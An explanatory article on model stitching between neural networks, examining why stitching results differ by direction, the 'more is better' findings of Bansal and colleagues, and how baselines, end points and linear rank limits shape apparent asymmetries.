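# Asymmetric model stitching and the "more is better" effect

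## What is model stitching, and why does its direction matter?

Model stitching compares the internal representations of two trained neural networks. A researcher takes the early layers of one network, joins them to the later layers of another through a small trained connector, and measures how well the hybrid does the task. If the hybrid does about as well as the network that supplied the later layers, the two networks are compatible where they were joined, at least in that direction.

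Direction matters because the result can change when the two networks swap roles. A wide network's early layers may work well with a narrow network's later layers, while the reverse combination fails. Sometimes the stitched network outperforms the network that supplied its later layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, reported such gains when the early layers came from a network with more training data, more width or longer training, and summed them up as "more is better". It is not obvious that these experiments show the stronger network's internals include everything in the weaker network's, plus something extra.

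### Layers, activations and representations

The networks in these experiments are chains of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a list of numbers. Each later layer takes the previous layer's numbers and returns new ones, until the last layer returns a score for each possible answer. A layer's activations are the numbers it returns for a given input, and its representation is the mapping from inputs to activations. We can cut the chain between any two layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls everything before the cut the representation map and everything after it the task map.

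Two networks that start from different random weights end training with different weights, even on the same data. The seventeenth activation in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. This leaves open whether the two networks are doing different things or the same thing with their activations in a different order.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, invented stitching to answer this. They built hybrids called "Franken-CNNs" around AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on validation images. When they plugged another network's early layers straight into AlexNet, the error rose above 99%, close to random guessing among a thousand classes. With a trained connector, the early layers of a second network trained on the same images gave an error of 43% when joined at the first convolutional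 layer, 46% at the second, third and fourth, and 50% at the fifth. Early layers from a network trained on photographs of places did equally well at the first layer but reached 65% error at the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the earliest layers are generic image codes and that deeper ones are more specific to their task. Although they used the term "equivalence", all the hybrids they reported fed another network's early layers into AlexNet's later layers, never the reverse.

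### Building a stitched network

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, the network that supplies the later layers is the receiver, and the connector is the stitch layer. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train two networks and freeze both, so that none of their weights change again.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender up to its cut and the receiver after its cut.
3. Insert a stitch layer that turns the sender's activations into a list of the length that the receiver's remaining layers require.
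4. Train the stitch layer, and nothing else, on the training data.
5. Measure the error of the whole hybrid on test data and compare it with the error of the intact receiver.

In an image network, a layer's activations form a grid of positions, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The usual stitch layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position. It can mix, rescale or drop channels, but it cannot move information between positions. Between two layers of 64 channels, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, not counting constant terms. In a transformer, a network that splits its input into pieces called tokens, the stitch layer applies one linear map to every token. Bansal and colleagues mostly worked with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They put a normalisation step on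 either side of the 1×1 convolution to make training easier.

Step 4 can be done in two ways. In task-loss training, the stitch layer learns only to make the hybrid's final answers correct, as in Bansal and colleagues' work. In feature matching, it learns only to reproduce the activations that the receiver's own early layers would have produced for the same input. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both on pairs of networks with the same architecture. On a 20-layer ResNet, task-loss training nearly restored the receiver's accuracy, while feature matching did clearly worse and collapsed at several layers. However, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that task-loss training's high scores can mislead. They found that even a linear stitch layer can push the receiver to right answers through activations unlike those in the intact receiver.

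### The stitching penalty and its sign

Write $f_{\le k}$ for the sender's first $k$ layers and $g_{>\ell}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $\ell$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the family of stitch layers that the experimenter allows, and let $L$ be the loss or error on the task. The best stitched loss is then

$$L(f \to g) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ f_{\le k}\big),$$

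where $\circ$ joins functions, the rightmost acting first, and "inf" is the lowest value that stitch layers in the family can reach or approach. The stitching penalty is the difference from the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty}(f \to g) = L(f \to g) - L(g).$$

If a receiver misclassifies 10% of test images and the hybrid misclassifies 13%, the penalty is 3 points. If the hybrid misclassifies 8%, the penalty is −2 points. When the penalty is zero or negative, the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's own.

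Bansal and colleagues write the opposite in their original definition, where they call a representation at least as good when the penalty is "non-negative". The same wording is in the published conference version. This must be a slip, because they define the penalty as stitched loss minus receiver loss and elsewhere describe an improvement as a negative penalty. They also switch the network labels, with network A supplying the early layers in the abstract and the later layers in the body.

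Researchers cannot compute the infimum exactly, so they train the stitch layer by gradient descent on the training set and estimate the penalty on the test set. A high measured penalty may therefore mean either that the family contains no good stitch layer or that training did not find one.

When the sender is strong and the receiver weak, the choice of baseline can also reverse the finding. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) measures its "stitching penalty" against the average accuracy of both parent networks. Suppose the sender has 5% error, the receiver 15% and the hybrid 12%. The penalty is −3 points against the receiver, which is an improvement, but +2 points against the parents' average of 10%, which is a loss. The choice made little difference in the paper's main comparison, because those networks all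 had about 91% accuracy.

### Why the stitch layer must be weak

A sufficiently powerful stitch layer could learn to turn any representation into any other. It would then be solving the task itself, and we could learn nothing about the sender from a good score. Removing the stitch layer doesn't work either, as the 99% error in AlexNet shows, because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test. Retraining all of the receiver's later layers is not a solution either. Bansal and colleagues tried this on top of an untrained network and found that the procedure could fail to distinguish it from a trained one.

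They chose a small, trainable layer. They required the hybrid to belong to the same architecture family as the receiver, and a 1×1 convolution meets this requirement because one can fold it into a neighbouring layer. They also varied the convolution's size from 1×1 to 9×9 for two ResNet-18s trained from different random initialisations, and the test error hardly changed.

Still, some weak stitch layers are more restricted than others, and the choice of family determines which differences between networks count. The same two networks can look almost interchangeable with one family and noticeably different with another. Godfrey and colleagues restricted the stitch layer to reordering channels and rescaling them by positive factors. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell by less than 10 points at all but one of the layers they tested. When they allowed any linear map plus a constant, they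 nearly recovered the original accuracy.

To check whether the stitch layer alone could explain a hybrid's good performance, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the sender. If a hybrid built on such a network performs well, the sender's learned features cannot be the reason. The penalty was high when the cut was deep in the network but low in the early layers. They took the low values to mean that early layers behave much like random ones, and noted that a different similarity score gave the same result. A more cautious conclusion is that a good stitch near the input is weak evidence about anything the sender learned, whereas a good stitch deep in the network is at least better than a random sender achieves.

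Smith et al. (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on images. A stitch may therefore succeed because the sender's activations already fall into convenient clusters, whatever those clusters represent. The control with a randomly initialised sender does not rule this out, because such a sender presumably lacks these clusters in its deep layers.

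### One number for a pair, or two

The main rival to stitching is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which scores how similar two sets of activations are. Feed the same inputs to both networks, put the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

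where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Exchanging $X$ and $Y$ leaves it unchanged, so a pair of representations gets one number. Stitching gives the pair two, one for each choice of sender.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate what CKA misses with a thought experiment. If a representation is padded with 1,000 useless coordinates of random noise, CKA between the original and the padded version falls, even though the useful content is the same. For example, if the original has 64 uncorrelated coordinates and every coordinate, real or random, has variance one, CKA is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1000/64}$, or about 0.25. A linear stitch layer can discard the extra coordinates when mapping from padded to plain, and fill them with zeros when mapping from plain to padded. The stitching penalty is therefore zero in both directions, provided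 the padded receiver ignores the extra coordinates.

If the 1,000 extra coordinates instead carry information that the padded network needs, still uncorrelated with the first 64, CKA is still 0.25, but the stitching penalties now differ by direction. From padded to plain, the stitch layer can still discard the extra coordinates, and it may even improve the plain receiver by mixing some of their information into the 64 coordinates. From plain to padded, a linear map cannot rebuild the missing coordinates, so the receiver loses accuracy. CKA gives the same low score whether the extra coordinates are useless or useful, while stitching in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

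Another advantage of stitching is that its units are easier to interpret: a penalty of 3 points of error has a plain meaning, unlike the gap between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. However, the penalty depends on the chosen task, whereas CKA requires no labels.

Linear probes are the other common tool. A probe is a linear classifier trained directly on one layer's activations, and its accuracy measures how well a linear rule can predict the class from them. Probes work badly for early layers, where the classes are not yet linearly separable, so an early layer of an excellent network will usually score below a late layer of a mediocre one. Stitching replaces the linear classifier with the receiver's remaining layers, which can separate classes that a linear classifier cannot. A probe also involves only one network, so it cannot show whether two networks are compatible.

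### Possible outcomes, and two accounts of them

For two networks, call them 1 and 2, the penalties can fall out as follows.

| Outcome | 1 sends to 2 | 2 sends to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions work | about zero | about zero |
| Only one direction works | about zero | clearly positive |
| Neither works | clearly positive | clearly positive |
| Receiver 2 improves | negative | any value |

A researcher who tests only one direction cannot tell the first row from the second. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue formally in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that one good stitch establishes only a one-way relation, and that a claim of similarity requires a good stitch in each direction.

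Under the sameness account, two networks have equivalent representations up to a simple change of coordinates. A stitch layer that can make that change would reproduce the receiver's own activations, so we would expect penalties near zero in both directions. A failure in one direction or a large improvement would be inconsistent with the strict form of this account.

On the containment account, one network's representation carries, for each input, all the task information in the other's, and perhaps more. The richer network should then work as a sender, and its receiver should improve if the extra information gets through the stitch layer. The poorer network should fail as a sender when it lacks something the richer receiver needs. These predictions assume that the stitch layer and the receiver can extract the information, which may not be possible even when it is present.

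Bansal and colleagues favoured a looser kind of sameness, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario after Tolstoy's line about happy families. In this scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same features, and better networks learn better versions of them. A better curve detector could then improve a weaker network, and a worse one could harm a stronger network, even if neither network holds a kind of information that the other lacks. Containment predicts the same pattern of penalties, so the signs of the two penalties are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

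## What did the "more is better" experiments find?

Bansal and colleagues contrasted the "Anna Karenina" scenario with an opposite extreme, "snowflakes", in which a network can perform well in exponentially many ways and each training run ends at a different one. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights could then have completely incompatible internals, and networks that also differ in data, width or task could be even less alike. Bansal and colleagues presented both scenarios as simplified pictures of what training might do, and used stitching to see which one real networks resemble.

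The two pictures predict different results when the sender is a better network than the receiver. If successful networks are snowflakes, the receiver can't use the sender's features, however good they are, and the hybrid should do worse than the intact receiver. If the Anna Karenina scenario holds, the hybrid should do better than the intact receiver because the sender has better versions of features they share. Bansal and colleagues called this second prediction "more is better." They paired it with "all roads lead to Rome," the prediction that networks of similar quality should be able to exchange early layers without much loss, even if they learned by different methods.

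*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) starts from this scenario and adds the claim that the representation networks converge on reflects a statistical model of the reality behind the data. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reopens the question of whether networks and brains converge on universal representations at all.

### Networks of similar strength

To judge whether a gain from stitching is remarkable, we need to know how much error stitching usually adds. Bansal and colleagues took two networks of the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and cut them at each position in turn. For networks with $L$ layers, this gives a sequence of hybrids $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_L$, where $S_i$ takes its first $i$ layers from the sender and the rest from the receiver. $S_0$ is therefore the intact receiver and $S_L$ the intact sender. If every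 hybrid in between has an error close to that of the originals, the pair is "stitching-connected".

Bansal and colleagues tried this with 18-layer ResNets at half, normal and double width, a 164-layer ResNet, a plain five-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer pretrained on 5 million synthetic images. All the pairs were stitching-connected, with penalties of at most about 3 points. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of images gave a similar result. They conjectured that almost any two networks produced by the same ordinary training procedure are stitching-connected.

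They then changed the training method. The receiver was a 50-layer ResNet trained with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The senders had the same architecture but learned their features from unlabelled images, using SimCLR, SwAV or DINO, and only their final linear classifier was trained with labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, they stitched a SimCLR network and a label-trained network in both directions, and the penalty never exceeded 3 points, about the same as between two label-trained networks with different starting weights.

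So the penalty for stitching networks of similar strength is between zero and a few points. A stronger sender has to improve the result by more than that for the penalty to become negative.

### Three ways to strengthen the sender

The "more is better" experiments all used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of training images, the number of epochs (passes through the training set) and the width of the network.

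| What varied | Senders | Receiver | Did a pair swap roles? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 | 10,000 | No, only the sender varied | The 25,000-image sender improved the receiver |
| Training time | 40, 80 and 160 epochs | 80 epochs | No, only the sender varied | Longer-trained senders did better |
| Width | 0.25×, 1× and 2× | Narrower or wider than the sender | Yes | Wider senders improved narrower receivers, "but not vice versa" |

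The size of the gains appears only in plotted curves, not as a number in the text, so this section covers only the direction of the effect and roughly where in the network it occurs.

Stitching a sender trained on 25,000 images to a receiver trained on 10,000 lowered the receiver's error, while a sender trained on 5,000 images raised it at some cuts. These results don't show whether reversing the direction of stitching between the same two networks would change the result. Testing that would also require making the 10,000-image network the sender and the 25,000-image network the receiver.

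If the stitch layer was trained on all 50,000 images, its extra data could explain some of the hybrid's improvement over the intact 10,000-image receiver. The hybrid with the 10,000-image sender would share any such advantage, so comparing the two hybrids is fairer and more informative than comparing a hybrid with the intact receiver.

It is also unclear which receiver the published plot shows, because Bansal and colleagues describe it in three conflicting ways. In the main text, it is the network trained on 10,000 images. In one appendix passage, they cite the plot as evidence that layers trained on more data are compatible with "the 5K model". In another, they cite it for a 5,000-image sender joined to a receiver trained on the full dataset. According to the first two descriptions, more data helped. With a full-data receiver, every sender in the series would have been trained on fewer images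 than the receiver, so there would be little reason to expect a gain. The table above follows the main text, which describes the series most fully.

In the training-time experiments, the senders were snapshots of one network at different points in its training, and the receiver was the snapshot at epoch 80. The 80-epoch hybrid is therefore a self-stitch, a network joined to itself, and the 160-epoch sender is the same network after 80 more epochs. Compatibility is less surprising here than between two independently trained networks, but Bansal and colleagues still considered the result non-trivial because long training might have changed the representations greatly.

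Bansal and colleagues trained their ResNets for 64,000 steps. At steps 32,000 and 48,000, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to a fifth of its previous value. If epoch 80 is the midpoint of training, as they describe it, the receiver stopped training just as the first cut arrived. Error usually falls quickly after such a cut. The 160-epoch sender benefited from both more training and smaller steps, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

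The width series is the only one for which the main text reports both directions. Its networks had 16, 64 and 128 channels in the first layer (0.25×, 1× and 2× width). The phrase "but not vice versa" is ambiguous. It could mean that a narrow sender badly damages a wide receiver, or only that it does not improve one. An appendix describes the penalty between the 0.25× and 2× networks as small in the early layers, without specifying which network was the sender. If the narrow network was the sender, the failure must occur in deeper layers. The stitch layer may also contribute, since a linear map from 16 channels can supply a wider layer with at most 16 independent signals.

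In all three series, some improvement is automatic. At the deepest cut, the hybrid is the intact sender, so the penalty equals the sender's error minus the receiver's. A sender with 8% error and a receiver with 12% must give a penalty of −4 points there, however the two networks work internally. Cuts close to the end are nearly as uninformative, because the sender has already done most of the processing. The evidence for "more is better" is strongest in the middle of the network, where the receiver still has to do substantial processing on features it did not learn.

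### Which layers account for the difference

In the data series, the senders performed about equally well when the cut came after the first few layers. When it came in the middle layers, performance fell quickly as the sender's training set shrank. Bansal and colleagues concluded that some layers are more "data hungry" than others, and that each layer has its own sample complexity, the number of examples needed to train it. The training-time series showed a similar pattern, and early layers settled sooner than later ones.

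Even an untrained sender has a low penalty at cuts near the input, which may explain why the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images differ little there. We therefore can't conclude from their similar scores at these cuts that they learned equally good features.

*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) contains a lemma that suggests why random early layers do so well, although its subject is not stitching. A convolutional layer slides small filters $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ over its input $x$. If a 1×1 convolution with weights $a_{ji}$ follows, its $j$-th output is

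$$\sum_i a_{ji}\,(w_i * x) = \Big(\sum_i a_{ji}\,w_i\Big) * x,$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. The 1×1 layer has in effect built a new filter by mixing the old ones. Suppose the first layer has 64 random filters, each covering 3×3 pixels in three colours. Each filter is a list of 27 numbers, and 64 random lists of 27 numbers will almost certainly span every possible list of that length. A 1×1 stitch layer could then reproduce any first-layer filter the receiver ever learned, even though the sender learned none.

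The equation holds only if nothing nonlinear comes between the two convolutions. ResNets repeatedly set negative activations to zero, so the stitch layer's ability to repair a random sender should fade with depth. This fits the high penalties Bansal and colleagues found at deep cuts. Experiments on whole networks support the general idea. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, networks with frozen random filters lost only 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy if their blocks had trainable 1×1 convolutions after the filters, while those without them lost at least 16 points.

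Jarrett and colleagues had already found in 2009 that random filters could work almost as well as learned ones in networks of two or three layers, according to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). That paper used a larger network and found that even features from a distant task were better than random ones.

Bansal and colleagues also weakened senders by degrading their training labels, not their images. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects such as ships and trucks. Others trained on the usual ten classes, but with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. The receiver was a normal CIFAR-10 network. Throughout the first half of the network, layers from the two-class sender and the senders with 10% and 50% random labels were as good as the receiver's own. Only the sender with entirely random labels did worse.

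That exception works as a control. If any sender could pass in the first half of the network, the one trained on pure noise should have passed too. It did not, so at least some cuts in that half depend on what the sender has learned. The sender doesn't seem to need to have learned much, though. The two-class network was not trained to separate cats from dogs, and its own outputs can't distinguish them, but a ten-class receiver using its early features could still tell them apart about as well as before. A network's accuracy on its own task is therefore a poor guide to how well its early layers will work with another network.

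The data-hunger finding also led to a prediction that did not depend on stitching scores. If the first and last layers need little data, it should be possible to train them on few images, freeze them, and train only the middle layers on the full dataset. To choose the layers, Bansal and colleagues stitched a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on all 50,000, using each as sender in turn, a test they report only in an appendix. With the 5,000-image network as sender, the penalty was close to zero at layers 0 and 1. With the 50,000-image network as sender, they chose layers 8, 9 and 11 by the same criterion. In this second case, "close to zero" presumably means close to the error of the full-data network, since the 5,000-image receiver should have improved a good deal.

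If that reading is right, the asymmetry between these two networks depends on where they are cut, and the weaker network falls short mainly in its middle layers. Its first layers are good enough for the stronger network, and its last layers can use the stronger network's features well.

In the freezing test, the network came within 2% of the original's accuracy according to the main text, and within about 3% according to the appendix. The main text also says the first three and last three layers were frozen, but the appendix lists the five layers above. In both accounts, about half the network had been trained on only a tenth of the data, and accuracy fell only slightly.

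This supports the claim about layers that need a lot of data, but less firmly than it might seem. The middle layers could adapt to whatever the frozen first layers supplied, and Bansal and colleagues had found that retraining can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one. They do not report a version of the test with random first layers, which would show how much the 5,000 images contributed to those layers. The frozen last layers are a stricter constraint, because the retrained middle layers had to produce features that the last layers could already use.

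### What CKA gives for the same networks

Bansal and colleagues computed CKA for pairs of networks from each series. CKA was as low as 0 at some layers for the pair trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 for the 0.25× and 2× networks, with the low values in the early layers. For the snapshots at 80 and 160 epochs, they report only that the representations were similar under CKA. For comparison, CKA was between 0.35 and 0.9 for the SimCLR and label-trained networks, which could be stitched in both directions with a penalty of at most 3 points.

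In their summary table, Bansal and colleagues class both the data result and the width result as "far". That label seems harsh for the width result, which has a CKA of 0.7, particularly as they argue elsewhere that CKA values are hard to interpret. The data result is more striking because the stitch works well even though CKA is close to zero, which needs an explanation.

A value of exactly zero would mean that no coordinate of one representation has any linear correlation with any coordinate of the other, and a linear stitch layer could then recover nothing of the receiver's usual activations. A value near zero is much less restrictive. Suppose the two networks share ten uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and each network also has one large coordinate of its own with variance 100, unrelated to everything else. Linear CKA is then

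$$\frac{10}{100^2 + 10} \approx 0.001.$$

A linear stitch layer can still copy the ten shared coordinates perfectly, so the penalty is zero if the receiver's later layers ignore the large coordinate. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, but the task may depend on other directions. Bansal and colleagues did not check whether this happened between their 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks, but it would reconcile the two measurements.

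Because CKA is symmetric, the claim that more is *better* rests on the stitching results alone.

### Compatibility and modularity

The better network's layers improved the weaker network, but Bansal and colleagues stressed that theory did not guarantee this. A network trained on few images might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky or of horizontal lines, while one trained on many images might have learned only complex features, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weaker network's later layers might then have had no way to decode the better network's features.

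This counts against the strong form of the snowflakes picture, in which better training leads to internal representations that other networks cannot use. It is weaker evidence that larger training sets, wider networks and longer training produce better representations "of the same type", because the receiver's error could fall either when the sender has additional features or when it has better versions of shared ones.

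Bansal and colleagues concluded from the three series together that neural networks are modular in the sense that one can plug in better layers without retraining the whole network from scratch. This is a fair description of what they did, but someone still has to train a stitch layer on labelled examples for each new combination. In the "more is better" experiments, the sender and the receiver also had the same depth and basic design, and both were trained on CIFAR-10. Bansal and colleagues worked only with images and suggested trying language next.

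Their recipe does not carry over unchanged to larger models with more varied training. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, found that training with the task loss alone failed badly for large vision models stitched at shallow layers, where the small CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 had been easiest to stitch.

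## How much of the difference between directions comes from the measurement?

Suppose a strong network's early layers improve a weak network, while the weak network's early layers make the strong one worse. Some of this pattern would appear whatever the two networks had learned, so it does not by itself show that the strong representation has something the weak one lacks. The two penalties use different baselines, the first and last cuts have fixed results, and a linear stitch layer can do more from wide to narrow than from narrow to wide.

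### Two receivers, two baselines

Call the strong network $S$ and the weak one $W$, and write $E$ for error. When the weak network sends, the penalty subtracts $E(S)$. When the strong network sends, it subtracts $E(W)$. The difference between the two penalties is therefore

$$\text{penalty}(W\to S)-\text{penalty}(S\to W)=\big[E(W\to S)-E(S\to W)\big]+\big[E(W)-E(S)\big].$$

Only the first bracket depends on stitching. The other is the gap between the intact networks, which we knew beforehand.

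In an invented example, $S$ has 5% error, $W$ has 10%, and both hybrids have 8%. The penalty is +3 points when $W$ sends (8% minus $S$'s 5%) and −2 points when $S$ sends (8% minus $W$'s 10%). The hybrids perform equally well, so this five-point difference comes entirely from the baselines. Godfrey and colleagues used the parents' average error as the baseline, which here is 7.5%. Both penalties would then be +0.5 points, with no asymmetry.

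The penalties of +3 and −2 are still correct. The weak network improved and the strong one got worse, which matters to anyone deciding whether to replace a network's early layers. But the five-point difference between them doesn't measure how much better one network's features transfer than the other's.

The same thing happens with real networks. Mai and colleagues stitched together DINOv2, a large vision model trained only on images, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text, and tested the hybrids on classifying satellite images. With a cut at layer 22 of 24 and their recommended training method, the hybrids reached 72.2% accuracy with SigLIP2 as the sender and 71.8% with DINOv2. Linear classifiers on the intact models reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Relative to these baselines, DINOv2 gains 25.5 points as a receiver and SigLIP2 gains 18.3. Of the 7.2-point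 difference between these gains, 6.8 points come from the difference between the baselines and only 0.4 from the difference between the hybrids.

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it doesn't remove the baseline's effect. Almudévar and Ortega score each direction as the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's, which in the invented example gives 92/95, or 0.97, one way and 92/90, or 1.02, the other. They trained stitch layers for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks and measured the difference between the two ratios. Most differences were near zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, which they attribute to information that one of the representations had lost. The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to a 50-layer ResNet, so their baseline accuracies presumably differed, which probably accounts for some of the tails.

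The problem disappears if the receiver stays the same and only the sender changes. For two senders $A$ and $B$ and one receiver $R$,

$$\text{penalty}(A\to R)-\text{penalty}(B\to R)=E(A\to R)-E(B\to R),$$

because $E(R)$ cancels. Bansal and colleagues designed their data and training-time series this way, so a baseline gap cannot explain why senders with more data or training did better. The drawback is that this design compares two senders, not two directions. To study a role swap cleanly, a researcher could run all four combinations, including each network stitched to itself, and compare only hybrids that share a receiver. $W\to S$ against $S\to S$ would show what the strong receiver loses with weaker features, and $S\to W$ against $W\to W$ what the weak receiver gains with stronger ones.

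### What the end points force

At the last cut the hybrid is the sender itself, so its error must be lower than the receiver's if the sender is the stronger model and higher if it is the weaker one. To see how this affects the cuts in between, suppose that in the invented example the hybrid's error changes linearly from the receiver's error to the sender's as the cut moves later.

| Position of the cut | Error, $S\to W$ | Error, $W\to S$ | Penalty, $S\to W$ | Penalty, $W\to S$ |
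|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 7.5% | 7.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| After the last layer | 5% | 10% | −5 | +5 |

Whenever both hybrids' errors fall between those of their parents, the penalty is negative in one direction and positive in the other. In a plot of these penalties, the strong sender would appear to help at every cut after the first and the weak sender to harm at every cut, even though the two halfway hybrids are equally good.

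Real hybrids can behave much like this. Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, joined pretrained networks of different sizes and found that the hybrids' performance moved smoothly and almost predictably between that of the original networks. However, they trained the joined networks further, so the parts were not frozen.

The constraint also extends slightly further into the network than the last cut. After the final block of a ResNet, the receiver has only an average over positions and a linear classifier left. If $G$ is the classifier's matrix, with one row for each of the ten classes, $M$ is the stitch layer's matrix, and $a$ is the sender's averaged activations, then the class scores are $GMa$, leaving out constant terms. If the rows of $G$ are linearly independent, we can choose $M$ so that $GM$ equals any ten-row matrix we like, including the sender's own classifier.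 The hybrid can then copy the sender exactly, whatever the receiver learned, so a stitch at this cut is in effect a linear probe of the sender.

The same constraint applies to the control with an untrained sender. An untrained ten-class network has an error of around 90%, so hybrids built on it have to get worse as the stitching point nears the end of the network. Part of the rise in their penalty with depth is therefore automatic.

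When the networks are stitched at a middle layer, the construction does not guarantee that the hybrid's error will fall between the parents' errors, and it could be higher than both if the features match poorly.

Researchers who study *mode connectivity*, or whether low-error paths join two trained networks, call such a rise a barrier. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) looks for barriers by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's and then mixing their weights. On CIFAR-10, there was a barrier between two ResNet-20s of ordinary width, and it shrank to zero as the networks became wider.

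For stitching, we could define the barrier as the highest error at any cut minus the error of the worse parent. When a strong network sends to a weak one, the receiver is the worse parent, so there is no barrier if the penalty is at or below zero at every cut. Bansal and colleagues report that their stronger senders stayed compatible with the weaker receiver and improved it. The absence of a barrier at the cuts between the end points is the part of "more is better" that the end points do not explain.

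A similar test works in the reverse direction. If a weak sender has 10% error and a strong receiver has 5%, a hybrid error of 8% is not surprising, since it falls between the two. If the hybrid's error were 20%, the two networks would be incompatible at that cut in a way that their accuracies do not predict.

### From narrow to wide

In the width series, a linear stitch layer from the narrowest network's first layer to the widest network's turns the sender's 16 numbers $a$ at each image position into $Ma+b$, where $M$ is a matrix with 128 rows and 16 columns and $b$ is a constant vector. Every output is $b$ plus a combination of the 16 columns of $M$, so the outputs fill a slice of at most 16 dimensions in the receiver's 128-dimensional space. The normalisation steps before and after the convolution rescale each channel separately, so they cannot add dimensions.

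A stitch layer from wide to narrow also has 2,048 weights and a maximum rank of 16, but the narrow receiver has only 16 dimensions. The stitch layer can therefore discard or combine the sender's surplus channels and still produce any activation the receiver might need.

The limit is on what a linear map can do, not on how much information the sender holds. On a 32 × 32 grid, 16 channels contain 16,384 numbers, while the original colour image contains 3,072, so the narrow layer could in principle preserve the whole image. If one of the sender's channels holds a number $x$, and the receiver needs $x$ in one channel and $x^2$ in another, a linear stitch layer cannot compute $x^2$ from $x$, although a slightly more flexible one could. A failed linear stitch from narrow to wide is therefore weak evidence that the narrow network has lost information.

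How much the limit reduces accuracy depends on how many dimensions the receiver uses. Near the input, it may use few, because each first-layer filter reads only 27 numbers, so before any nonlinear step, even 128 channels vary in at most 27 dimensions. Near the output, the representation only has to carry ten class scores. Any serious loss of accuracy from the limit is probably in the middle layers.

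Csiszárik and colleagues tested limits of this kind, though only between networks of equal width. They put a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions in the stitch layer of a ten-layer network. At the same rank, training the stitch layer on the task loss worked better than fitting it to the receiver's activations by least squares. They concluded that the directions in which activations vary most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task. We therefore can't predict the loss in accuracy from the variance that a 16-dimensional limit leaves out, and have to measure stitched accuracy.

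The rank limit cannot explain why wide senders improved narrow receivers. Even if the stitch layer can reach every activation, the useful features still have to come from the sender. The limit might explain why the reverse did not work, if "but not vice versa" means that narrow senders did serious harm. If it means only that they brought no improvement, the end points alone make that likely.

There is also evidence that the rank limit does not always decide which direction works better. Pan and colleagues found that joining a small network's early layers to a larger network's later layers gave better and more stable results than the reverse, even though their stitch layers were 1×1 convolutions subject to the same limit. They related this to the fact that networks usually get wider with depth. They then trained the joined networks, which let the layers adapt to one another, and by default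 they stitched only networks of neighbouring sizes. Their result doesn't contradict the width series, but it makes the rank limit less convincing as a complete explanation.

Width may also affect compatibility for reasons unrelated to rank. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of ResNet-20s of equal width, the hybrids came closer to the receiver's accuracy as both networks got wider. Like the vanishing barriers in *Git Re-Basin*, this suggests that wide networks are easier to match. Wide networks are also more accurate, averaging 94.77% at four times the normal width, compared with 91.95% at normal width. This baseline gap of 2.8 points is about as large as the highest stitching penalty Bansal and colleagues found between equally good CIFAR-10 networks.

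A width-matched comparison could separate these effects, for example by stitching one 2× network to another through a 16-dimensional bottleneck. The sender would then be as good as the receiver, but the stitch layer would have the same rank limit as one from the 0.25× network. If accuracy hardly fell, the rank limit could not be the reason that narrow senders do worse. If accuracy fell sharply, we could infer little about the quality of narrow senders' features from their failure.

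Another option is to enlarge the stitch layer's kernel. A 3×3 convolution reads 9 × 16 = 144 numbers at each position, enough to reach all 128 dimensions. Bansal and colleagues varied the kernel size, but only between networks of equal width, where width didn't limit how many dimensions the stitch could reach.

The rank limit also cannot explain why the 5,000-image network seemed to fall short in its middle layers, because the 50,000-image network had the same width.

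### What a directional claim should report

A paper that claims stitching works better in one direction should report the raw accuracy of both hybrids and both intact networks at every cut. Readers can use these four numbers to calculate the penalties or ratios, check whether a hybrid's accuracy falls between those of the two intact networks, and see how much of the asymmetry comes from a difference in baseline accuracy. If the networks differ in width, the paper should also give the number of channels on each side.

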